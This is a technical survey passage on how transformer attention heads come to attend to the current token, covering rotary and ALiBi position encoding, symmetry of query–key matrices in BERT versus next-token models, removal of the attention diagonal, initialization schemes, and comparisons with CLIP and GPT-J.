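The models do not seem to depend much on this ability. Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch and left the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated in one of them. The fastest remaining pair turned by only 0.1 radian per token, so a head would need a self-score of about 1,000 to put the current token 5 points ahead of the previous one by distance alone. This model's perplexity on Wikipedia was still 4.459, compared with 4.463 for ordinary rotary encoding. On a set of instructions it was slightly worse, at 6.468 compared with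 6.443. A model without any position encoding had a perplexity of 4.859 on Wikipedia and 6.643 on the instructions.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) went further in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removing rotary encoding from models trained with it. A model with 360 million parameters recovered more than 95% of its performance on standard tests after less than 5 billion tokens of further training, under 1% of its original training. Neither study examined what happened to the current-token heads. They may have formed again by other means, or the models may have worked without them.

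### Can a head do this without position encoding?

Barbero and colleagues say that a head can learn the diagonal pattern if, for any maximum text length and any small ε, some choice of weights makes every position give itself more than 1 − ε of its attention. Their Proposition 5.2 states that a head without position encoding cannot do this. The proof uses a text made of a start marker followed by the same token twice. The last two positions hold identical vectors, so the last position gives both of them equal attention. It also gives some attention to the start marker, which leaves less than half for itself.

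Theorem 5.3 states that a head with rotary encoding can learn to attend to the current position. The construction gives every token the same query and key, ψ. With a single pair of dimensions that rotates by g radians per token, the score at distance r is |ψ|² cos(rg). The fastest pair has g = 1. Because π is irrational, no nonzero whole number of radians equals a whole number of turns, so the score is highest only at distance 0. As ψ gets longer, the gaps between scores grow and the current position's share of attention approaches 1. Repeated tokens make no difference, because the scores do not depend on the tokens.

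The impossibility result requires the two copies to have identical vectors, which is certain only in the first layer. Barbero and colleagues also restrict the claim to a head working in isolation. In later layers, the causal mask can make the vectors differ. Suppose a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly, and its values are (1, 0) for the start marker and (0, 1) for the repeated token. Its output is (1/2, 1/2) at the second position, (1/3, 2/3) at the third and (1/n, 1 − 1/n) at the nth, so a later head can recover the position. According to Gelberg and colleagues, Kazemnejad and colleagues proved in 2023 that a first layer without position encoding can recover positions exactly, and that later layers can then imitate a position encoding.

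In practice this signal is weak far into a text. A current-token head would have to distinguish position 100, where the first number is 0.0100, from position 101, where it is 0.0099. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports on models trained on sequences where either the first or the last item mattered. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the models could learn to favour the first item but not the last.

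Depth does not help when all the tokens in a text are identical and there is no separate start marker. Gelberg and colleagues prove that, in this case, every head in every layer of a model without position encoding spreads its attention evenly. Read strictly, Proposition 5.2 therefore holds at any depth, but only because of texts that hardly ever occur.

Rotary encoding also makes current-token heads easier to learn. In untrained models, Gelberg and colleagues measured how much a small change in the weights can shift attention towards the current position. The effect was larger with rotary encoding than without, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Token vectors are very similar at the start of training, so without position encoding, little distinguishes one position from another. The measurement shows how quickly the pattern can form, but whether it forms depends on the gradient of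 the loss.

### How common these heads are in other models

In an appendix, Barbero and colleagues report a current-token head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This head uses the fast pairs much more than the other three heads in its group.

A larger survey comes from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They looked for heads that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to a fixed distance. They used 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each and left out the first four positions, which attract unusual amounts of attention. The heads they list for distance 0 add up as follows:

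| Model | Heads | Share of all heads | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77 | 17% | throughout, with 12 of the 16 heads in the last layer |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 61 | 6% | throughout, with 18 of the 32 heads in the last layer |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 23 | 3% | only in layers 15 to 26 of 28 |

In texts this long, a head that spread its attention evenly would average about 0.15% on the current position, so 10% is a strong bias toward it, though far below the near-total attention that Barbero and colleagues describe. Three heads in Gemma and two in Qwen2.5 average 100% on the current position after rounding, and two of the Gemma heads seem to be the ones Barbero and colleagues found.

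Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on random tokens, and the patterns mostly persisted. This shows that the heads do not depend on meaning, but it cannot show that they rely on distance. Random texts contain few repeated tokens, so a head that attends to tokens identical to the current one would also attend mostly to the current position.

The queries and keys are better evidence of whether a head matches tokens, because matching requires both to vary from token to token. In the heads that favour a distance from 0 to 4, at least one of the two hardly varies, with a single direction accounting for more than 90% of it on average. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama 3, this happens because the token embeddings have a large component in common, which the heads' weights pick out. The construction in Theorem 5.3 needs such a component, because without one a matrix can't produce nearly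 the same query from every token. In Qwen2.5, Cheng and colleagues attribute the effect to constant vectors that the model adds to its queries and keys. They report individual figures only for the strongest heads, so some weaker heads in the table may still match tokens.

They also confirmed the role of the fast pairs by stopping about a tenth of the pairs, chosen from the fastest third, from rotating. Average attention to the current position fell from 1.000 to 0.884 in Gemma's first-layer head and from 1.000 to 0.680 in the last-layer head. Doing the same with slower pairs changed nothing. Stopping the fast pairs also reduced the first-layer previous-token head's average attention to the previous position from 0.904 to 0.043, a larger drop, perhaps because its scores leave a smaller margin.

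Rotary encoding lets a head attend to the current position by distance, but trained heads sometimes do so by content instead. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer on puzzles that required following a chain of pointers back through a sequence. Once the answer had reached the final position, the remaining layers only had to keep it there, and their heads did this by content. Urrutia and colleagues distinguish the two by shuffling the tokens, since attention by content moves with the tokens while attention by distance stays at the same positions. According to *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), attention by content also predominates in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

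A model cannot use attention to the current position everywhere without side effects. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) made the 16th position of a text attend only to itself in every head and layer. That position then became an attention sink for other tokens. The share of heads that gave it more than 30% of their attention on average rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 47% in Pythia 1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues had observed that full stops and line breaks attend to themselves before they become sinks, and this experiment shows that attending to itself can turn a token into a sink. Most of the effect comes from the early layers, where an ordinary token needs other heads to mix in some context. In the last layer, attending to itself cannot turn a token into a sink because no later heads remain. This may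 be one reason Gemma and Llama 3 have so many current-token heads in their last layers.

### Other ways of encoding position

Learned position vectors, as in GPT-2, can also let a head attend to a specific distance. In the first layer, the part of the score that depends only on position is pᵢApⱼᵀ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the position vectors and A is the query–key matrix. In a current-token head, A must give each position vector its highest score with itself. The peak may be less sharp than with rotary encoding. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a first-layer previous-token head in a small model with position vectors. Its position scores peak one token back, but the current token and the token two back have the next-highest scores, and each gets about 7% of the attention.

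ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, favours the current token from the start. It adds nothing to the embeddings and instead subtracts m(i − j) from each score, where the slope m is fixed for each head. If all tokens have the same content score, the weights fall by a factor of e⁻ᵐ with every step back. In a long text the current token's share is then

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ + e⁻²ᵐ + …) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ

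A slope of 0.5 gives 39%. In a layer of 16 heads, the slopes range from 0.71 to 0.004, giving 51% to 0.4%. The steepest head would pass the 40% threshold of Súkeník and colleagues before any training.

But training does not change the slope, which limits how sharply such a head can focus by distance. If the previous token is identical to the current one, a first-layer head with slope m can give the current position at most 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) of its attention, which is 62% for a slope of 0.5. Gemma's heads do not have this limit, because training can lengthen their queries and keys.

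At the other end of the range, *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) found that between 31% and 44% of the heads in four BLOOM models attend mostly to the first token. These are concentrated among the higher-numbered heads. Schallon attributes this to steep distance penalties, but by the paper's formula these heads have the gentlest slopes, between 0.031 and 0.004 in the 16-head models. It seems more likely that they can attend to the distant first token because a gentle slope penalizes distance only slightly.

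### What a test of the weights can miss

In GPT-2, the query–key matrix and the vectors a head reads determine all its scores. Rotary encoding puts a rotation between the two weight matrices:

score(i, j) = xᵢ W_Q R(i − j) W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d

where R(i − j) turns every pair by its own angle. At distance 0 there is nothing to turn, so the plain matrix W_QW_Kᵀ still gives the correct self-score. It gives the wrong score for every other position, and so cannot show that a head puts the current position ahead by distance.

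Barbero's construction shows how badly the test of Zhao and colleagues can fail here. Let c be a direction of length 1 that all token vectors share, and let the head turn this component into the same query and key, ψ. The entry in row a and column b of its query–key matrix is then

|ψ|² cₐ c_b

The diagonal entries are squares, so none is negative, but the ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal entries is only 1 if the coordinates of c are all the same size, and about 1.6 if they follow a normal distribution. The threshold for a Markov head is 8, so a head that gives practically all its attention to the current token in any text can still fall far short of it.

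Passing the test is still informative because the trace argument for random embeddings holds under rotation, which changes neither a token's score with itself nor the expected score of zero between different tokens. The test also remains exact for any part of the queries and keys that a model leaves unrotated. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the score in such a model as the sum of a rotated and an unrotated part. GPT-J is such a model, so a negative result for one of its heads would not rule out that the head uses distance to attend to the current position.

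For first-layer heads, a better test would be to compute μW_QR(r)W_Kᵀμᵀ for distances r = 0, 1, 2, …, where μ is the average token embedding. A head that finds the current position by distance would show a clear peak at r = 0. Later layers have no fixed set of input vectors, so researchers have to measure their attention on actual text, preferably text with many repeated tokens.

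## BERT and other masked-word models: symmetric weights and removable self-attention

GPT-2, Gemma 7B and the two-layer model all learned to predict the next token, and Zhao and colleagues attribute Markov heads to this objective. Testing that claim requires models trained on a different objective. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to restore hidden words from the words on both sides. Its attention heads work like those of GPT-2, but without a causal mask.

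### The current token at a hidden position

Masked-word training picks a random set M of positions, often about 15% of a text, and hides the tokens there. The loss counts only the predictions at these positions:

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | the visible tokens), summed over the positions i in M

When "sat" is hidden in "the cat sat on the mat", a masked-word model receives in its place a marker that is the same for every hidden word. A first-layer head that attends only to its own position therefore outputs the same vector there whether the missing word is "sat" or "slept". In a next-token model, by contrast, the current token is a real word and is often the most useful single token for predicting the next one.

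This is slightly less true of BERT's original recipe, which replaces 80% of the selected tokens with the marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. When a selected position holds an ordinary word, that word is therefore the right answer about half the time, but the residual stream already carries it forward.

Heads that attend to tokens similar to the current one also have trouble singling out the current token when it is a [MASK] token. A text of 128 tokens contains about 15 [MASK] tokens, and at each one, such a head scores all of them alike. None can get more than about 7% of the attention unless the position vectors help to tell them apart.

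Attending to the current token can still be useful at visible positions. The loss excludes predictions at those positions, but masked positions attend to them in later layers, and a current-token head could transform a visible word's representation before then.

BERT's lack of a causal mask also changes the baseline for measuring attention to the current token. Every position in BERT can attend to all n tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives its own position exactly 1/n. For 34 tokens that is 2.9%, compared with an average of 12% across positions in a left-to-right model.

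### Where BERT's heads attend

Early work on BERT relied on pictures of attention tables. According to *SparseBERT* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2021), several such studies from 2019 emphasized the importance of the diagonal.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured attention in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, over 1,800 short texts. For each head, they averaged the attention at every distance from 63 tokens back to 63 tokens ahead. In the early layers, heads attend more to earlier tokens than to later ones, and three heads in layer 2 give almost no attention to later tokens. In the late layers, most heads attend more to later tokens. German and Arabic versions of BERT follow the same trend.

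They summarize each layer by the average distance its heads attend to, but this average cannot identify current-token heads. It is zero both for a head that attends only to the current token and for one that splits its attention evenly between the two neighbouring tokens.

Pascual and colleagues also used gradients to trace each head's output back to the original input words. After layer 4, the input words contributed much more evenly than the attention weights suggest, because earlier layers had mixed information between positions. A late head in BERT that attended only to the current token would therefore still pass on information from many words.

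### Why two-way training favours symmetric weights

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compare what the two objectives do to a query–key matrix A. In their analysis, each use of position j to predict the token at position i adds a multiple of one table to A:

ΔA ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xᵢᵀxⱼ

The outer product xᵢᵀxⱼ also appears in the full gradient for a single head. The number βᵢⱼ measures how much a higher score for j would improve the prediction at i. The derivation leaves out softmax, so, unlike the full gradient, it does not compare each position with the average of the others.

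In two-way training, i can attend to j and j can attend to i, so the pair contributes

βᵢⱼ xᵢᵀxⱼ + βⱼᵢ xⱼᵀxᵢ

The two tables are mirror images of each other, and their sum is symmetric if βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ are equal. The theorem assumes that they have the same sign and similar sizes. This means, for example, that "cat" helps to predict "sat" about as much as "sat" helps to predict "cat". With the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both β at 0.5, the pair adds

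| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Row 2** | 0.5 | 0 |

In left-to-right training only the later token can attend to the earlier one, so just one of the two entries appears.

Masked-word training weakens the argument, because a pair contributes both terms in the same text only if both of its tokens are hidden. If 15% of the tokens are hidden, about 15% of the terms meet this condition. Saponati and colleagues estimate about 25% for typical masking rates of 15% to 30%. In the first layer, both vectors in such a pair mostly represent the marker that replaces hidden tokens. In later layers, the vector at a hidden position may resemble the missing word. A text that hides "cat" and another that hides "sat" could then contribute nearly mirror-image terms. This might explain why the late layers became more symmetric than the early ones in the masked-word models that Saponati and colleagues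 trained.

Their theorem about next-token training predicts a few unusually large columns. Suppose a token with vector y helps to predict many other tokens. Its total contribution to A is

(Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ)ᵀ y

Each column of this table is a multiple of the summed vector, and each row is a multiple of y. If the coordinates of y all have the same variance but those of the xᵢ do not, the expected squared length of a column, divided by that of row a, is

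average variance of the coordinates of xᵢ / variance of coordinate a

A few coordinates with very high variance raise the average, so most rows are shorter than the columns. When many tokens help predict a single one, the rows become longer than the columns.

Next-token training therefore produces large columns if most tokens serve as context more often than as targets. The theorem assumes this without proving it, and it cannot be true of every token, because the total counts for the two roles are equal across all tokens. The last step also uses a lemma about variances that is false in general. For example, a variable that is always 10 or −10 has a much higher variance than a standard normal variable, but only the normal variable can exceed 11. The evidence for large columns therefore comes mainly from measurements.

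A large column b makes the attention score depend heavily on coordinate b of the source token. Tokens with an extreme value in that coordinate can then attract attention from many positions, whatever those positions contain. This resembles first-token attention more than attention to the current token.

### Symmetry in trained models

To measure symmetry, Saponati and colleagues split A into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part N and compare their Frobenius norms:

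s = (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖A‖²

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and about 0 for a large random one. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which does not fit the stated range of −1 to 1. If the factor went into the calculations, all the scores below are twice too high, but the comparisons between models still hold.)

The directionality score is (R − C)/(R + C), where R is the total length of the unusually long rows and C that of the unusually long columns. A negative score means that columns dominate. These are the medians over the layers of each model:

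| Model | Objective | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked-word | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| BERT-large | masked-word | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked-word | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ALBERT-base | masked-word | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked-word | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 small | next-token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| GPT-J | next-token | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | next-token | 0.00 | −0.64 |
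| Mistral 7B | next-token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

ModernBERT barely differs from GPT-2 small in symmetry. Like Llama and Mistral, it uses rotary encoding, and the product of the query and key weights does not include the rotations. Position encoding may therefore account for part of the difference in symmetry between the older masked-word models and the newer next-token models. BERT-base and GPT-2 small allow a cleaner comparison because both have 12 layers, the same width and learned position vectors.

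The directionality scores are less consistent. The smallest BERT model has a score of −0.79, more extreme than that of any next-token model in the survey. Llama 3 8B appears twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

Better evidence comes from Saponati and colleagues, who trained 4-layer and 12-layer BERT models on three text collections with both masked-word and next-token objectives. Scores for symmetry and column dominance both started near zero. The masked-word versions became more symmetric, while the next-token versions developed more dominant columns and, in the middle layers, strongly antisymmetric matrices. Differences in size and data can't explain this result, but the objective alone may not be responsible, because the next-token versions also had a causal mask.

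### What symmetry means for the current token

Two-way training strengthens the symmetric part of the query–key matrix. A token's score with itself depends only on this part, but strengthening it does not necessarily raise that score.

The negative of the identity matrix is symmetric, yet it disfavours the current token. The 2×2 example above has only zeros on its diagonal. A symmetric pair of updates changes the trace by 2β(xᵢ · xⱼ), so the trace rises if the tokens that help predict each other have similar vectors and falls if their vectors point in opposite directions.

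A Markov head does not need a symmetric matrix either. For example, suppose a 64×64 matrix has entries just above 8 on the diagonal and 1 or −1 everywhere else, and each off-diagonal entry is the negative of its mirror image. This matrix passes the test of Zhao and colleagues, and every token's self-score is positive, at about 8 times the squared length of its vector. However, the matrix's symmetry score is only about 0.01.

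GPT-2 small's low median score is therefore compatible with its three Markov heads. Moreover, Saponati and colleagues sum the query–key matrices of all the heads in a layer before scoring them, which can hide a few heads with positive diagonals. Applying Zhao's test to each of BERT's heads would show more directly whether masked-word training produces Markov heads.

### Removing the attention diagonal from BERT

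Shi and colleagues measured how important each entry of BERT's attention table is. They gave every pair of positions a learned number Pᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 and added −c(1 − Pᵢⱼ) to the attention score, with c a large constant, so that a value near 0 blocks the connection and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. They trained these numbers together with BERT-base on texts of 128 tokens. Each of the 12 heads had its own table of these numbers, shared across layers.

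Averaged over the heads, the diagonal was the least important part of the attention table. Connections to neighbouring tokens were the most important, followed by those to the special tokens that mark the start of a text and the boundaries between sentences. Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022), in *Breaking BERT*, also found neighbouring tokens the most important when they restricted BERT's attention in different ways.

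Shi and colleagues then trained BERT-base from scratch with the diagonal blocked in every head. As a control, they trained another version with 128 random entries blocked, the same number as on the diagonal. The table gives averages over three repetitions on GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tests), SWAG (a test of common sense), and two versions of SQuAD (questions about a passage).

| Version | GLUE (test) | SWAG | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
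|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 79.7 | 82.5 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| No attention diagonal | 80.3 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 |
| 128 random entries blocked | 79.4 | 81.6 | 87.0 | 74.2 |

The gains may be partly due to chance. On RTE, a small test of logical inference, blocking the diagonal lowered the score by 1.1 points on the development questions and raised it by 1.0 on the test questions. But there is no sign that BERT needs the diagonal.

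The diagonal makes up less than 1% of the full attention table, but a larger share in models with few connections. The Star-Transformer, a sparse design, keeps only 3.9% of the entries, and about a fifth of these are on the diagonal. Removing these diagonal entries lowered the average GLUE score only from 78.9 to 78.6. Across eight sparse designs, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.7.

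Shi and colleagues credit the residual stream, which carries each token's vector past the attention step. They also prove that transformers without the diagonal, meaning each token's attention to itself, can still approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences if the text has at least three tokens. Earlier proofs relied on the diagonal. In the new proof, attention shifts one token at a time by an amount that depends on the other tokens, until the results identify the whole sequence. The residual stream supplies the token's own value. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

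The residual stream is probably a more important explanation than the uninformative markers at hidden positions, because next-token models have no such markers and also did slightly better when Zhai removed each token's own value from the heads' outputs. In both cases, the models were trained without the component from the start. Blocking attention to the current token in an already trained BERT model could do more harm, because its later layers have learned to use what its current-token heads output.

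Machine translation models allow two-way and left-to-right attention to be compared within one model, because the encoder reads the whole source sentence while the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced the learned self-attention in both parts with fixed bell curves over nearby positions. In the best version, the encoder heads centred on the previous and next tokens, and the decoder heads on the previous and current tokens. This version scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 30.0 for learned attention.

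The decoder benefited from having both kinds of head. It scored 27.4 when its lowest and highest layers had only previous-token heads, and 28.1 when half of those heads were changed to current-token heads. The encoder had a weaker setting in both runs. You et al. did not report a version with encoder heads centred on the current token, so the result does not show that such heads would be useless there. The bell curves are also wide enough that a head centred on a neighbour still gives about 24% of its attention to the current token.

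### Building the pattern in before training

If attention to the current token is useful early in training, starting with suitable weights should help. Trockman and Kolter's *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) took this idea from a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. After training on ImageNet, many of its heads had query–key matrices with clearly positive diagonals, while the value–output matrices tended to have negative diagonals.

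This model never predicted a next token, so a positive diagonal does not require the next-token objective. The classification objective did not guarantee one either, because the diagonals were much less prominent when the same kind of model was trained only on CIFAR-10, a small set of images in ten classes. Trockman and Kolter found a less clear pattern in GPT-2, a next-token model whose query–key diagonals were often negative. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that next-token prediction generally produces Markov heads.

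Their method starts each head close to

W_QW_Kᵀ ≈ α₁Z₁ + β₁I  and  W_VW_O ≈ α₂Z₂ − β₂I

where I is the identity matrix, Z₁ and Z₂ are random, and the four numbers control the balance between noise and diagonal. The method then factorizes the first matrix into query and key weights of the right size. Some noise is useful here. If a head put exactly 100% of its attention on the current token, small changes in the scores would not change the weights, and the query and key matrices would receive no gradient.

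With sinusoidal position vectors, the near-identity matrix raises the scores of neighbouring tokens as well as the current one, because nearby positions have similar vectors. The negative value–output diagonal makes each layer start by subtracting part of the vectors it reads, much like the erasing heads that Elhage and colleagues noticed.

In vision, a 12-layer model with three heads per layer improved from 86.1% to 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a small model improved from 67.8% to 71.9% on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain was only about half a point with a longer training recipe designed for vision transformers.

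The separate contribution of the query–key matrix is unclear. On CIFAR-10 the full method reached 91.4% in a model with more heads, compared with 87.4% when only the wave-shaped position vectors remained. The two halves of the method, each used alone, gave 89.2% and 87.2%, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which half did better.

The same method brought smaller gains in next-token language models. Perplexity fell by about 3% on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text (from 84.84 to 82.34), and by about 2% on the larger WikiText-103 (from 28.87 to 28.21). Copying GPT-2's positive value–output diagonals instead did not help.

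Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models first on 164 million tokens of artificial patterns, in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours, and then on ordinary text. This lowered perplexity on text by up to 6% in the main experiments. It also worked better than a control, a mimetic initialization based on first-order statistics, which may differ from Trockman and Kolter's. When they reset parts of the network between the two stages, resetting the attention weights did the most harm. The useful structure in attention weights therefore seems to go beyond simple statistics.

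For masked-word models, Saponati and colleagues tried a simpler initialization that set W_K equal to a random W_Q. The table shows the final loss and the share of training that symmetric initialization saved in reaching the ordinary model's final loss.

| Model and training text | Ordinary start | Symmetric start | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw comments | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
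| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw comments | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The benefit was smaller in the deeper model, which gained nothing on Jigsaw, the smallest dataset. The matrices initialized as symmetric lost some of their symmetry during training but remained more symmetric than the randomly initialized ones.

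Saponati and colleagues attribute the improvement to symmetry, but starting with the query weights copied into the keys also favours the current token. With random weights and 64 numbers per query, as in both of these models, the diagonal entries of the query-key weight product are on average about 10 times as large as the others, so nearly every head begins as a Markov head by Zhao's threshold of 8. With inputs of variance 1 and BERT's usual starting standard deviation of 0.02 for the weights, the current token would get about 8% of the attention in a text of 128 tokens, ten times an even share.

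Initializing W_K to −W_Q instead would keep the matrix symmetric but make its diagonal negative. If this sped up training equally well, symmetry would be the likely cause of the speedup. Otherwise, the early attention to the current token would account for at least part of it.

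## CLIP's text encoder and GPT-J: does next-token prediction produce these heads?

BERT differs from GPT-2 in both its attention mask and its training objective, so it is hard to tell which one shapes its heads. CLIP's text encoder allows a closer comparison because it uses a left-to-right attention mask, as GPT-2 does, but OpenAI trained it to match captions with images. Zhao and colleagues found no Markov heads in this encoder or in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that EleutherAI released in 2021. The CLIP result fits their claim that next-token prediction produces Markov heads, but the GPT-J result is harder to reconcile with it because GPT-J was also trained to predict the next token.

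### One vector per caption

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million images and their captions. Take a batch of N pairs, and let uᵢ be the vector for image i and cᵢ the vector for its caption. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, give the loss as the sum of two parts:

image to text: −(1/2N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ]

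text to image: −(1/2N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uⱼ, cᵢ)/τ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and τ is a learned temperature that controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. The first part is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images.

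Suppose a batch has two pairs with these similarities, and τ is 0.1:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bus in a street" |
|---|---|---|
| **Photo of the dog** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Photo of the bus** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Dividing by τ turns the first row into 3 and 1, so softmax gives the dog photo's own caption a probability of 88%. The bus photo's scores are 2 and 3, which gives its caption 73%. Applying softmax to the columns gives the dog caption's photo 73% and the bus caption's photo 88%. The average negative logarithm of these four probabilities is 0.22, compared with ln 2, or 0.69, if every match had equal probability.

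A caption affects this loss only through its one vector. The text encoder places each caption between a start marker and an end marker. It accepts at most 77 tokens, as Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*. According to *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024), the encoder has a causal mask, so the end marker is the first position that can attend to the whole caption. CLIP computes the caption's vector from the last layer's output at that position.

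### What this training asks of the heads

Let e be the position of the end marker and zᵢ the last layer's output at position i. The loss depends on the text only through zₑ, so

∂L/∂zᵢ = 0 for every i ≠ e

The last layer's attention table has a row for every position, but only the end marker's row affects the loss. Training therefore does not push the last layer's heads to attend to the current token at "dog" or "beach". Captions in the standard COCO dataset average 13.5 tokens. CLIP's training scores one vector for a caption of that length, while a next-token model would make about a dozen predictions.

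Like the marker that replaces hidden words in BERT, the end marker is an uninformative current token because its embedding is the same in every caption. If every head in every layer attended only to its own position there, captions of the same length would have identical final vectors, and the loss for two such captions could not fall below 0.69. Some heads must therefore bring in information from the words. A later head can then usefully attend to the end marker and transform the information gathered there, but this adds no new information from the caption.

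In earlier layers the words do get a training signal, because the end marker attends to them in later layers. A first-layer current-token head could give each word a vector more useful for matching captions to images. CLIP's objective could therefore produce current-token heads in the first layer, where GPT-2 small has its three Markov heads.

Lee and Choi measured where the end marker attends in the last layer, using instructions such as "Please segment the player wearing green cleats". On average, 0.68 of its attention went to the start marker, 0.15 to the words of the instruction and 0.14 to the description of the object. That leaves about 0.03 for the end marker itself and anything else. If these figures are averages over the layer's 12 heads, then even if one head accounted for all of that 0.03, it would put only about a third of its attention on the current position.

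The start marker can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every caption. More than two thirds of the end marker's attention in the last layer therefore goes to a position that carries no information about the text. This looks like the first-token attention of ordinary language models, and it suggests that CLIP's heads attend mainly to the first token when they have little information to add. The measurement covers only the end marker, so it doesn't show how much the words attend to themselves.

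The image encoder has a similar imbalance. Its loss also depends on a single summary vector, and Lee and Choi show that the gradient reaching each image patch is roughly proportional to the attention the summary position gives it. In their tests, patches showing the object named in the text had unusually low similarity to the text's vector, which they attribute to the weak training signal these patches receive.

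### The comparison with GPT-2

GPT-J and CLIP differ from GPT-2 small in more than their objectives. The table describes the text encoder of the CLIP version that Lee and Choi studied; smaller versions have a width of 512.

| | GPT-2 small | CLIP text encoder | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | next-token | contrastive | next-token |
| Training text | web pages | image captions | the Pile |
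| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 768 | 4,096 |
| Numbers in each query | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Position encoding | learned vectors | learned vectors | rotary, on a quarter of each query |
| Longest text (tokens) | 1,024 | 77 | 2,048 |
| Markov heads | yes | no | no |

GPT-J shows that the next-token objective does not guarantee Markov heads. Zhao and colleagues call GPT-J's result surprising and suggest that the training data and their scale may be responsible. They attribute CLIP's result to its contrastive objective.

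CLIP's architecture is close to GPT-2's, but both its objective and its training text are different. The text alone could explain the missing heads. In GPT-2 small, all three Markov heads match repeated words, which is useful in a long document where a name comes up again. A caption of 13 tokens rarely repeats anything except words like "a", so such heads are of little use to an encoder trained on captions, whatever its objective.

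Lavoie and colleagues provide evidence that changing the training text can change attention even when the objective stays contrastive. They studied Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions of several sentences. The position that provides the caption's vector attended mostly to early tokens, and its attention declined steadily after the first ten. Long captions usually open with a summary, and moving that summary to fourth place lowered retrieval accuracy by 9.7%. They then fine-tuned CLIP on captions without the opening summary, with the remaining sentences sampled at random and padding added in front, and attention became much more even across positions. They did not measure current-token attention, but the experiment shows that a difference in attention between two models need not come from their objectives.

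Zhao and colleagues also used each pretrained model as the starting point for a model that controls simulated robots. The scores below are averages over three runs, and higher is better. "Medium", "replay" and "expert" are three collections of recorded movements used for training.

| Task | From scratch | GPT-2 | CLIP | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.4 | 77.9 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Hopper, replay | 74.1 | 77.9 | 76.1 | 72.9 |
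| Hopper, expert | 108.6 | 111.7 | 109.2 | 109.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 74.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| Walker2d, replay | 71.9 | 74.0 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107.6 | 108.1 | 107.9 | 108.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.8 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 39.2 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 92.1 |

Over the nine tasks, the models average 75.3 when trained from scratch, 77.9 when initialized from GPT-2, 75.5 from CLIP and 75.7 from GPT-J. Hopper-medium accounts for 44% of GPT-2's advantage over training from scratch. On the three HalfCheetah tasks and Walker2d-expert, the four models score within 0.6 points of each other.

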